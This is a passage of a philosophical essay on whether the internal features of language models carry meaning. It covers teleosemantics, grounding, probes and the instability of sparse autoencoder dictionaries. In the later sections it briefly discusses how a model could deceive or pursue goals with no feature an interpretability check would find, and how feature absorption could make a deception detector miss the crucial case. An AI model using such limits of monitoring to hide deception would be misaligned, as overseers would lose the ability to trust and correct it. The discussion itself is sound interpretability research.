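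Teleosemantics does better at explaining mistakes. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why natural selection preserved hearts. Likewise, the frog's fibres are there because they led its ancestors to food, so a strike at a seed is a failure. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains that, on this account, a state represents something only if the mechanism that produces it has the right history of selection and other parts of the system use it in the right way. Defenders of teleosemantics disagree about what the frog's state represents. Ruth Millikan holds that it represents food, because that is what the strike has to get, while Karen Neander holds that it represents small, dark, moving things, because those are what the visual mechanism responds to.

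The appeal to history also has an odd consequence. Donald Davidson imagined lightning hitting a swamp and, by chance, producing a perfect duplicate of a living person. This "Swampman" has no history, so on the functional account his brain states mean nothing, even though he walks and talks like the original. Nicholas Shea, who defends a related theory, accepts that a newly created Swampman would not immediately have settled content. A language model has no evolutionary history either, but it has a training history. If learning can confer functions, as Shea and others think, a direction could have the function of indicating dogs because doing so helped reduce the network's errors.

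Those who favour inferential role say that a state means "dog" because it follows from "poodle" and leads to "animal" and "barks". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) attributes an argument of this kind to Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who conclude that a model trained on text can capture important aspects of meaning. The account works best for logical words. If a state follows from A and B together, and each of them follows from it, then it surely means "A and B". The account works less well for words like "dog", because every new fact about dogs changes the inferences, and it is hard to say which changes alter the meaning.

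A map represents a city partly because the distances between its dots match the distances between places. Language models contain similar patterns. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes experiments in which probes recovered the coordinates of cities from models' activations better than chance, and others in which the large language model GPT-3, after a few examples, placed new colour words roughly where they belong in a standard colour space. But resemblance is easy to find, because any three dots in a row match any three towns if one can choose the relation among the towns, such as their alphabetical order. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think that resemblance contributes to content only alongside causes and history.

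Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for externalism in 1975. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both say "water", and their brains are in the same state, but the first man's word refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ. Human bodies contain water, so the doubles can't be identical, but the argument also works with a substance found only outside the body. If people on each planet trained a network on their own texts, and the texts matched word for word, the two networks could have identical internal states that referred to different things.

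Many philosophers reply that the two men share something important, since both drink the liquid and wash in it. They say this shared "narrow" content explains behaviour, and a feature list might capture it even if it missed the difference between H₂O and XYZ. Externalism can also count in favour of language models. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarises an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that the text models receive consists of words with a history of use, not bare strings. People can refer to Napoleon without having met him because they inherit the name from earlier speakers, and perhaps a model does the same. Rhee accepts this but adds that the historical chain doesn't explain how the name guides what the model does, and that explaining this requires looking inside the model.

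### Swapping every word

Where Twin Earth changes the things that words refer to, another argument changes the words themselves and keeps the network the same. It starts with a training corpus in which every word is a single token, and a fixed permutation π of the vocabulary that replaces each word i with π(i) everywhere. If π turns "dog" into "piano" and "barked" into "melted" but leaves "the" alone, "the dog barked" becomes "the piano melted".

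A language model has an embedding matrix E, whose row Eᵢ is the vector that the network receives for word i. It also has an output matrix W. If h is the network's final activation vector, word j gets the score Wⱼ·h, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Now make a copy of an untrained network and move the rows to match the permutation:

E′_π(i) = E_i and W′_π(j) = W_j.

We could train the original network on the original corpus and the copy on the permuted one, using the same passage order and the same random numbers.

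1. Where the original corpus has word i, the permuted corpus has π(i). The copy looks up row π(i) of E′, which equals Eᵢ, so both networks receive the same vectors.
2. The layers in between have the same weights and operate only on vectors. They therefore produce the same activations in both networks, including the same h.
3. The copy's score for π(j) is W′_π(j)·h = W_j·h. It gives "piano" exactly the probability that the original gives "dog".
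4. The correct next word has changed in the same way, so both networks make the same error. The correction to row π(i) in the copy equals the correction to row i in the original, and all the other weights receive equal corrections.
5. The two networks still match after this update, so by the same reasoning they match after every later one.

Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models*, proves the part of this argument about networks with fixed weights. Extending it to training requires an update rule that treats all rows alike, as the usual ones do. The argument depends little on permuting the initial embeddings, because networks usually start from random rows and every ordering of the same rows is equally likely. Training many networks on each corpus without matching their initial embeddings would therefore produce the same range of networks, apart from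 the labels.

After training, the direction that becomes active for "dog" in the original network becomes active for "piano" in the copy. All activations and interactions between features are the same in both networks. A researcher who had all these numbers, but not the list that pairs rows with words, couldn't tell which word went with the direction. So internal structure alone does not attach words to things.

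The argument doesn't prove that the internal states lack content, or even that their content differs between the two networks. The people who wrote the original corpus were writing about dogs, and the permuted corpus is their text in cipher. A causal theorist can therefore say that the direction is about dogs in both networks, and an inferential-role theorist can agree, since the direction's role hasn't changed. The difference appears when English speakers use the copy and read "piano" as meaning piano. Training history and users both link words to things in ways that the internal structure does not.

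It also doesn't follow that one structure would fit any part of the world equally well. Dogs eat, age and have puppies, and pianos don't, so a reading that swapped "dog" and "piano" would have to reinterpret many other words to keep the text true. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) shows how much structure can reveal. A model that captures the statistics of a language can work out a hidden permutation of its symbols from a long enough passage, much as people solve a newspaper cryptogram. But people who solve cryptograms already know English. Structure lets them match the cipher to English, whose connection to the world must have come from something else.

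A small experiment weakly supports the same view. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained small language models on simple stories, some with each content word replaced by a made-up one, and measured how well the models' activations predicted people's brain responses to language. The average scores were similar, at 0.107 for the ordinary stories and 0.115 for the altered ones. However, shuffling the word order made no detectable difference either, so the measure may not be sensitive enough to detect much about meaning.

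### Meaning as something an organism does

If internal structure doesn't connect a system's states to the world, embodied critics suggest that an organism's abilities and needs do.

The embodied account begins with James Gibson's affordances. Whether a step affords climbing depends on the climber's legs as well as the step. William Warren found in 1984 that both tall and short people judged a step climbable without using their hands if it was no higher than about 0.88 of their leg length. By that ratio, someone with legs a metre long could climb an 80-centimetre step, but someone with 80-centimetre legs could manage only about 70 centimetres. A description of the step alone can't explain this difference. Affordances don't rule out representations, though, because a feature could encode the ratio of step height to leg length.

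Francisco Varela argued that meaning also depends on an organism's needs. Sugar has the same molecular structure wherever it occurs, and chemistry explains why a bacterium can use it. But in his view, sugar is food only in relation to an organism that has to feed, such as a bacterium that swims towards higher concentrations of sugar and uses it to keep itself going.

A cell has needs because it must keep producing itself, a process called autopoiesis, or cease to exist. Evan Thompson, who worked with Francisco Varela, treats this self-production as the beginning of mind. In his view, a living thing makes sense of its surroundings by responding to them according to what they mean for its survival.

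Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed that autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a cell either maintains itself or falls apart. It doesn't explain how conditions could be better or worse for a living cell, or how the cell could respond to a danger in time. He therefore added to the account adaptivity, the capacity to detect and correct movement towards the limits of survival. A bacterium that changes course as its energy runs low is adaptive in this sense.

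Enactivists and defenders of teleosemantics both trace standards of success and failure to survival, but teleosemantics bases them on past selection and enactivism on present self-maintenance. The two theories imply opposite conclusions about some cases. Swampman has no history of selection, but he has to eat and breathe from his first moment, so on the enactive account he makes sense of his surroundings at once. A language model has a history of training but does nothing to keep itself in existence, so it may meet the teleosemantic condition but not the enactive one.

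Varela's account does better at explaining why sugar is good for the bacterium than why any of the bacterium's states is *about* sugar. *Escherichia coli* also swims towards some molecules that it can't use as food. Calling this a mistake requires saying what the bacterium's state indicated, which is the same problem that arose for the frog.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think such cases raise what they call the hard problem of content. Science can show that a frog's internal state varies with flies and that natural selection favoured frogs with such states. In their view, neither fact gives the state content that could be true or false. Selection works on what happens to frogs, and a frog that catches flies does equally well whether we describe its target as flies or as small, dark, moving things. Hutto and Myin draw the radical conclusion that the frog responds skilfully to flies without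 representing them. They accept that some thinking has content, but hold that it depends on language and other shared practices. Suzi Travis, in an essay on enactivism, reports the complaint that nobody has convincingly explained how creatures get from contentless skills to thoughts with content.

Their position also bears on language models, which learn from the products of the practices that Hutto and Myin regard as the source of content. Someone who agrees with them about frogs still has to decide whether learning from those products counts as taking part in the practices.

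### Codes and their readers

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron as encoding a property of the world, such as the orientation of a bar. The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that such a code often means something to the experimenter but not to the animal. A code needs a reader who knows what the signals could stand for. Brette writes that "neural codes carry information only by reference to things with known meaning" (quoted in a study by Davies-Barton and colleagues, described below).

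Suppose a neuron fires 40 times a second for a vertical bar and 20 times for a tilted one. If the contrast is halved, both rates halve too. A rate of 20 could then come from a tilted bar at full contrast or a vertical one at half contrast. The experimenter can infer the orientation from the rate because she chose the contrast and kept it fixed. The animal didn't choose the contrast, so it can't infer the orientation from this neuron's rate alone.

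Defenders of neural codes can answer that an animal has many neurons. If another neuron prefers tilted bars and responds to contrast in the same way, the ratio of the two firing rates reveals the orientation at any contrast. But then, as with probes on artificial networks, they have to show that later stages of the brain use the ratio.

What a probe finds in a network can depend heavily on the categories the experimenter chooses. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small network, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They then probed its activations for the state of the board. Simple linear probes did poorly at reading whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing, while more complex probes did well. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked very well with the categories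 "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, and m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then c = m × t. Suppose the network encodes m and t along separate directions, and a linear probe estimates c as am + bt + k. When m and t are both +1 or both −1, c is +1. The probe's correct outputs for these two cases would add up to 2k, so k must be 1. When m and t have opposite signs, c is −1, and the two outputs again add up to 2k, so k must be −1. No linear probe can therefore recover c in all four cases, but a probe that can multiply m by t can.

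The rules of Othello explain why "mine" and "yours" are useful categories for the network. A legal move traps the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, whichever colour the player has. An embodied critic could reasonably compare these categories to affordances, since they depend on who is about to act. But the network predicts moves for both sides and has no stake in winning, so "mine" is also an observer's word for what the direction tracks. The case supports Brette's warning about imposing an experimenter's categories, but it doesn't show that a list of directions fails to capture content, because researchers found the better categories with the same kind of probe.

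### Grounding a language model

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* explains this symbol grounding problem with a learner who has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to sensory experience and building the rest on those.

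Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages by undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns and eventually answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, Bender and Koller think the octopus could not give a useful answer, because it has no idea what the words refer to. Today's chatbots answer such requests sensibly, so the story no longer works as a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller's main claim is about meaning, which they define as a relation between language and something outside it, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.

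*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) quotes the thesis that a model "trained purely on form will not learn meaning" and replies that meaning affects form. People write different things about bears and sticks because bears and sticks are different, and a model can learn from those differences in the text. This shows that text carries information about the world, but it leaves open whether learning from text makes a model's states about the world.

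There are limits to what text reveals about a speaker's intentions. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove one for any system that receives an utterance without its context. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. The uncertainty about M that remains after hearing U is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

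The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even with the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would remove. Suppose that a builder who shouts "Slab!" is equally likely to want a slab brought, removed, cut or measured, and that the situation always makes clear which. The word alone leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, all of which the context would remove. If p is the probability of guessing correctly and N is the number of possible meanings, the theorem gives

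p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(N − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. With N = 4 and p = 0.25, the right-hand side is 1 − (2 − 0.81)/1.58, which is 0.25. So even a perfect learner can't expect to be right more than a quarter of the time. The same limit applies to a person who hears only the word. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as context, and a chatbot does receive that. The theorem limits how much a representation of a single utterance can reveal about its speaker's intention, and leaves open whether a feature can be about slabs.

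Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can have internal states about the world without having a body. They call the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for *referential grounding*, and distinguish it from connections to sensory states or to other words. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have rich links between words, sights and movements, but like a language model, it would learn only from data that other beings produced by dealing with the world. Adding vectors for sights therefore wouldn't resolve a doubt about whether vectors for words are about anything.

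One account of referential grounding proposes two conditions, both from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and its history must give it the function of carrying that information. Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned about it from others, and a model adds one more link to such a chain.

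The function is harder to find. Predicting the next token is a task within language, and a model can succeed at it by repeating a popular falsehood. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a later stage of training gives the model the function of producing true statements, so that a false one counts as a failure. In that stage, people rank the model's answers, usually with truthfulness as one criterion, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The two also suggest, more tentatively, that examples in a prompt, or training on something like Othello, could supply a similar standard.

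Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude from this argument that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, has sensory data but wasn't trained for truth, so on this account it lacks referential grounding. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The language model doesn't learn from whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's body contributes nothing to its grounding. By contrast, an agent that learned the names of objects in a virtual world, and was rewarded for picking up the right ones, does qualify as grounded.

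Coelho Mollo and Millière's appeal to truthfulness has a weakness, because people can reward only what seems true to them. During training, "true" and "convincing to the person ranking the answers" nearly always go together, as "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" do for the frog. It is unclear which of them the training selected for, and teleosemanticists have no agreed way to decide. Rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs, would help, but only in some subjects. Coelho Mollo and Millière have since noted that models are now more multimodal and more often part of systems that use tools, which gives the models more opportunities for such feedback.

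Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions the value of successful grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a good answer to this. Neurons in the visual cortex may represent edges without understanding anything about edges, so a theory of content doesn't have to be a theory of understanding. A theory of content is enough for feature-based accounts, which aim to find out what a direction represents, whether or not the network understands it.

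### Information without a code

Not everyone who looks for meaning in a system's relation to its surroundings rejects neural networks as models of the brain. Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues, in *Debt-free intelligence*, a paper that first circulated in 2022 and came out in its final form in 2026, use ideas from Gibson to interpret autoencoders. These are networks that learn to copy their input to their output through a narrow middle layer, which forces them to find regularities in the data. (The sparse autoencoders of interpretability research are relatives, but their middle layer is usually wide.)

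The argument starts from an objection by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In information theory, a message with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, so a receiver has to know in advance which messages are possible and how likely each is. A single dot means "E" only to someone who knows Morse code. Anyone who describes the brain as decoding messages from the world must therefore explain how the brain got the codebook. Dennett described leaving this unexplained as taking out a loan of intelligence. The brain can't have acquired the codebook by perceiving the world if perceiving the world requires the codebook.

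Autoencoders seem not to borrow meaning from people, because they find regularities in data without being given labels. But they rely on their designers' assumptions, such as that small changes in the input usually go with small changes in its causes. Davies-Barton and colleagues reply that such an assumption is a condition under which the network works well, not knowledge the network uses. They conclude that autoencoders don't need a codebook because they aren't decoding messages. An autoencoder adjusts to structure in its data, as Gibson thought animals adjust to structure in light and sound.

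Gibson's followers give an example of such structure. An object of width s at distance D fills an angle of about s/D in the observer's view. As it approaches at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about sv/D². The angle divided by its rate of growth is D/v, which is the time until the object arrives. For a ball 20 metres away approaching at 10 metres per second, the ratio is 2 seconds. The observer doesn't need to know the ball's size, distance or speed to use this ratio. The expanding image carries the information through geometry, without relying on an agreed code.

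Davies-Barton and colleagues admit that it would take much more work to show that this is the better way to understand brains and artificial networks. One difficulty is that "adjusting to structure" doesn't by itself explain error. A network that learned from daylight scenes may do badly at night, and we would like to say what it got wrong. Language is another difficulty because their paper is about autoencoders, and the text that a language model learns from is unlike light. The image of a ball has to expand as the ball approaches, but nothing about dogs requires the word "dog", so the words in a corpus can swap places without altering the network.

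## Whether a network divides into parts that have meaning on their own

In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury strayed too, so they looked for another planet close to the Sun. There wasn't one, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. Each orbit tested Newton's laws together with assumptions about what else was in the solar system, so the failed prediction didn't show which of these to give up.

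In 1951, the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that statements about the world are tested against experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". Many philosophers of the time equated a statement's meaning with the experiences that would confirm or refute it. If they and Quine were both right, a statement has meaning only as part of a whole theory, a view called meaning holism.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holism makes meaning too unstable. If every belief about dogs helps determine what "dog" means, two people who differ over one of those beliefs mean different things by the word and so can't disagree about dogs. In a network, a single training step would change what every feature means. Holists usually reply that meanings can be similar without being identical. But then some connections matter more to a meaning than others, and researchers can look for those connections.

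### Dreyfus and the background

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related argument against the artificial intelligence of the 1970s, when programmers tried to supply computers with facts and rules. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past results and its jockey. But it may also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Any fact could turn out to be relevant, so a program needs rules for picking out the relevant ones, and those rules have exceptions that need further rules. Dreyfus concluded that people recognise relevance against a background of skills and shared practices that nobody can write down as a list of facts.

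Language models now cope well with cases like Dreyfus's horse race, where an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel might matter, although nobody gave them rules of relevance. This is consistent with Dreyfus's view that trained networks might escape the problem because they don't start from a list of what is relevant. But his argument raises a doubt about interpretability, since listing a trained network's features might be an attempt to write down what nobody could write down before training.

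The doubt is weaker than the original argument, however. Dreyfus's regress arises because something has to decide when each rule applies. A connection in a network takes effect without any such decision, so a finite set of connections can determine what is relevant, and the network's weights are such a set. It remains uncertain whether anyone can describe what the weights do in a form that people can read and that is much shorter than the weights themselves.

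### When analysis by parts works

Parts can interact strongly and still be easy to explain. For example, suppose a unit outputs max(0, a + b − 1), where features a and b are each 0 or 1. Switching on a does nothing if b is off, but raises the output from 0 to 1 if b is on. Describing what a does therefore requires mentioning b, but the formula still explains the unit completely.

A network is harder to explain through its features when too many interactions between them matter at once. Twenty features that can each be on or off have 20 individual effects, 190 pairs and 1,048,576 possible combinations. If each combination behaved in its own way, the only full explanation would be a table with over a million rows.

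In 1962 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described the condition that keeps this number down. A system is *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Simon's example was heat spreading through a building. Suppose two rooms each contain two cubicles. Each cubicle exchanges heat with the other cubicle in its room at a rate of 1 per hour for each degree of difference, and with each cubicle in the other room at a rate of ε. The temperature difference between cubicles in the same room then shrinks at a rate of 2 + 2ε, and the difference between the rooms' average temperatures at a rate of 4ε.

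If ε is 0.01, the first difference halves in about 21 minutes and the second in about 17 hours. For about an hour, one can study each room as if the other didn't exist. After that, each room's average is enough to predict what happens next. If ε is 1, both differences shrink at a rate of 4, and the division into rooms no longer helps.

Nothing in the design of a language model guarantees near-decomposability, because the components of every layer read from and add to the same vector. Whether training produces it anyway is an empirical matter. Kästner and Crook regard decomposability as a matter of degree and think that only a serious attempt at decomposition can show how far a given network allows it. (Anil Seth's doubts about separating levels in brains come up in a later section.)

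### The strong feature hypothesis

According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), some interpretability researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and then use the list to check, for instance, that the model would never lie. This hope relies on what Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the strong feature hypothesis in 2024. The hypothesis is that everything a network computes consists of operations on directions in its activation space, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both claims were true, a long enough catalogue of features and their interactions would completely describe the network.

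Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but thinks the strong hypothesis is probably false. He doubts that the world comes divided into simple concepts. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and it is unclear whether a network should have a direction for either or both. A larger dictionary doesn't settle this, because a large enough one could contain one item for every passage it was trained on.

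He also points out that a part can do an important job without representing anything in the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but someone who looked only at the program's inputs and outputs would struggle to say what the counter meant. Its meaning comes from how the program uses it. This is a modest form of holism that still treats the counter as a genuine part.

Smith's most important argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. Suppose a chess program chooses a move because it has searched thousands of continuations and found that this move tends to lead to better positions. The program has a state that records its choice, but it may have none that records a reason such as "this move protects the king". A bacterium behaves in ways that promote its reproduction without any internal state that represents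 reproduction as a goal. A model could likewise pursue a goal or deceive people without a feature for the goal or for deception.

If Smith is right, nobody can prove a model safe by inspecting a list of its features. But a system with tacit representations can still be analysed by parts. An engineer can explain the chess program completely by describing how it generates moves, evaluates positions and compares the results, even though none of these parts is the reason for the move.

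### Splitting and absorption

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to test whether a network has one correct list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define such a list as unique, complete and made of items that don't divide further. They compare feature dictionaries of different sizes, including eight for one layer of the small language model GPT-2.

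When a dictionary grows, some of its items split. In one case, a single item for base64 text became three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Other items are new. In one dictionary of 1,536 items, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Adding such items to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

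The larger dictionaries had a different fault, which was that their directions could be partly broken down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues showed this by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of these dictionaries. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of such components, a language model picked the original item from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions.

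Dictionaries contain such compounds because the training penalty favours descriptions that use fewer active items. A network that encodes three colours and three shapes needs only six directions, and describing a blue square takes two of them. A large dictionary can instead have nine items, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one.

The same incentive produces a more troubling fault, in which an item misses some of the cases that fit its apparent meaning. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied whether dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B contained items for the first letter of a word. One item seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate item for "short" was active instead.

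To see why, let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **w** the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the activation vector is **s** + **w**. With a separate item for each direction, both coefficients are 1 and the penalty is 2λ. With a merged item pointing along **s** + **w**, the only coefficient is √2 and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the merged item. Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption*.

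They also checked which item carried the information. Deleting the "short" item affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than deleting any other item. When they first removed the item's component along the "starts with S" direction, deleting the rest of it had little effect. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

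Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a dictionary to warn of behavior such as deception, because an item labelled "deception" could activate in nearly every test and still fail to activate in the case that matters. But it is poor evidence for holism about the network. Chanin and colleagues found the "starts with S" direction with a simple linear probe, which classified words better than any dictionary item did, so the network had a usable part that the autoencoder described badly.

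### Different runs, different dictionaries

If a dictionary records a network's real parts, training it again should give roughly the same items. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the items of the two dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of its two directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their items for the small language model Pythia 160M and 30 per cent for the much larger Llama 3 8B. Many unshared items still had clear interpretations, so an item that makes sense to a person may be missing from the next run.

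In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the items in a dictionary reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Deleting stable items damaged the reconstruction and the network's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable items also tended to respond to trivial things such as fragments of words.

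Individual unstable items rarely reappear, but the regions of activation space they cover do. Similarly, two surveyors can locate every point in the same field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east of a corner and the other measuring north-east and south-east. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that something like this happens where several features share a small region, and they reproduced the effect with artificial data. The real unit there may be the whole region rather than any single direction in it.

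They also repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights and found few stable items. Automatically written descriptions of the items could still get high scores, which is a good reason to distrust a plausible label on its own.

The share of stable items also depends heavily on how many may be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries at each of three limits. With a limit of 64 active items, 64 per cent of items were stable. This fell to 56 per cent with a limit of 128 and 3 per cent with a limit of 256, partly because most items in the dictionaries with the highest limit were almost never active.

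| Study | Network | Items in dictionary | Share of items that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% in one other run |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% in one other run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of 95 other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 64% in both of two other runs (64 active) |

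These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend, but Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. Lim and colleagues found that stability is fairly predictable. Using six measurements from a single run, they could rank a random stable item above a random unstable one 87 per cent of the time. The best single predictor was how close an item's direction lay to its neighbours. Isolated items were less stable, though the researchers had expected them to be more stable.

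A good reconstruction, by contrast, is little evidence that a dictionary has found the right items. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples of activations with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was almost as good, but only 2 per cent of the items in one set of dictionaries closely matched the reference. With 50 million, 29 per cent did. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries should eventually agree if, among other conditions, the training objective has a single best solution, apart from the order of the items. That condition fails where the surveyor's problem arises.

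### What the tools leave out

The GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues explained 83 to 90 per cent of the variation in the activations. The remaining 10 to 17 per cent may not be noise. The dictionaries that explained more also tended to be less stable.

Attribution graphs leave out more. When Anthropic's researchers applied them to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, they reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even in those cases they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure reflects the researchers' own judgement about prompts they chose, so it does not measure how much of the network divides into meaningful parts. A graph can fail because the network's computation on a prompt cannot be separated into such parts, or because the dictionary of features used to build the graph is poor.

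A 2017 experiment shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of their field to a simulated microprocessor, the MOS 6502, while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. A careless researcher might have concluded that a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong was specific to that game, although each transistor performs a simple operation that has nothing to do with any particular game.

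Jonas and Kording also measured how transistors' activity varied with the brightness of the screen and looked for patterns across the whole chip. They found plenty of structure but did not recover how the chip works. Holists sometimes cite the study, but engineers designed the microprocessor from separate registers and arithmetic circuits, making it about as decomposable as a complicated object can be, so the failure to find its parts was due to the methods used. The Donkey Kong transistor is equally awkward for interpretability researchers, because it shows that a selective effect on behaviour doesn't establish what a part does.

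### The evidence for meaningful parts

Interventions are more convincing when researchers use an account of several parts to predict a specific result, and that result occurs. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Anthropic's attribution graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had merely accompanied the answer, or if their effect had depended on everything else in the network, the swap would probably have produced nonsense or no change.

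A stricter test is to rebuild a part from an account of how it works. Chris Olah and colleagues studied neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Kästner and Crook describe how the researchers traced the neurons' inputs back through five layers, involving some 50,000 parameters, and found that simple edge detectors combine to form line detectors and then curve detectors. Using only this account, one of the researchers set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and its responses closely resembled the original's. This is strong evidence that the account captures how the curve detectors work, though vision is a favourable case and the first few layers of an image network are the easiest to understand.

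Understanding a network's parts can also explain failures that ordinary testing didn't anticipate. The image network CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and suggests that CLIP could make others like it.

If features were products of one network's particular history, other networks should have different ones. According to Lim and colleagues, research from 2024 found that the overall arrangement of dictionary items recurs across language models, especially in the middle layers. But they also cite a 2026 study in which much of the apparent agreement between networks disappeared after a correction for chance. The remaining agreement was about which inputs are close to which. This fits a moderate holism quite well, because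 the shared structure is a pattern of relations.

Other researchers share Williams and colleagues' view that a decomposition can be useful without being the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a good explanation always depends on what the person seeking it already knows and hopes to do.

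Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's own activations at each layer, so an explanation can be wrong even when it predicts every output. They admit that the project depends on what they call Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise.

The reply that a decomposition need not be unique defends findings that a feature exists much better than claims that one is absent. If a researcher finds a feature for Texas and shows that it controls the answer, it hardly matters that another dictionary would have divided the states differently. But if she finds no feature for deception, another dictionary might contain one.

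### The argument from complexity

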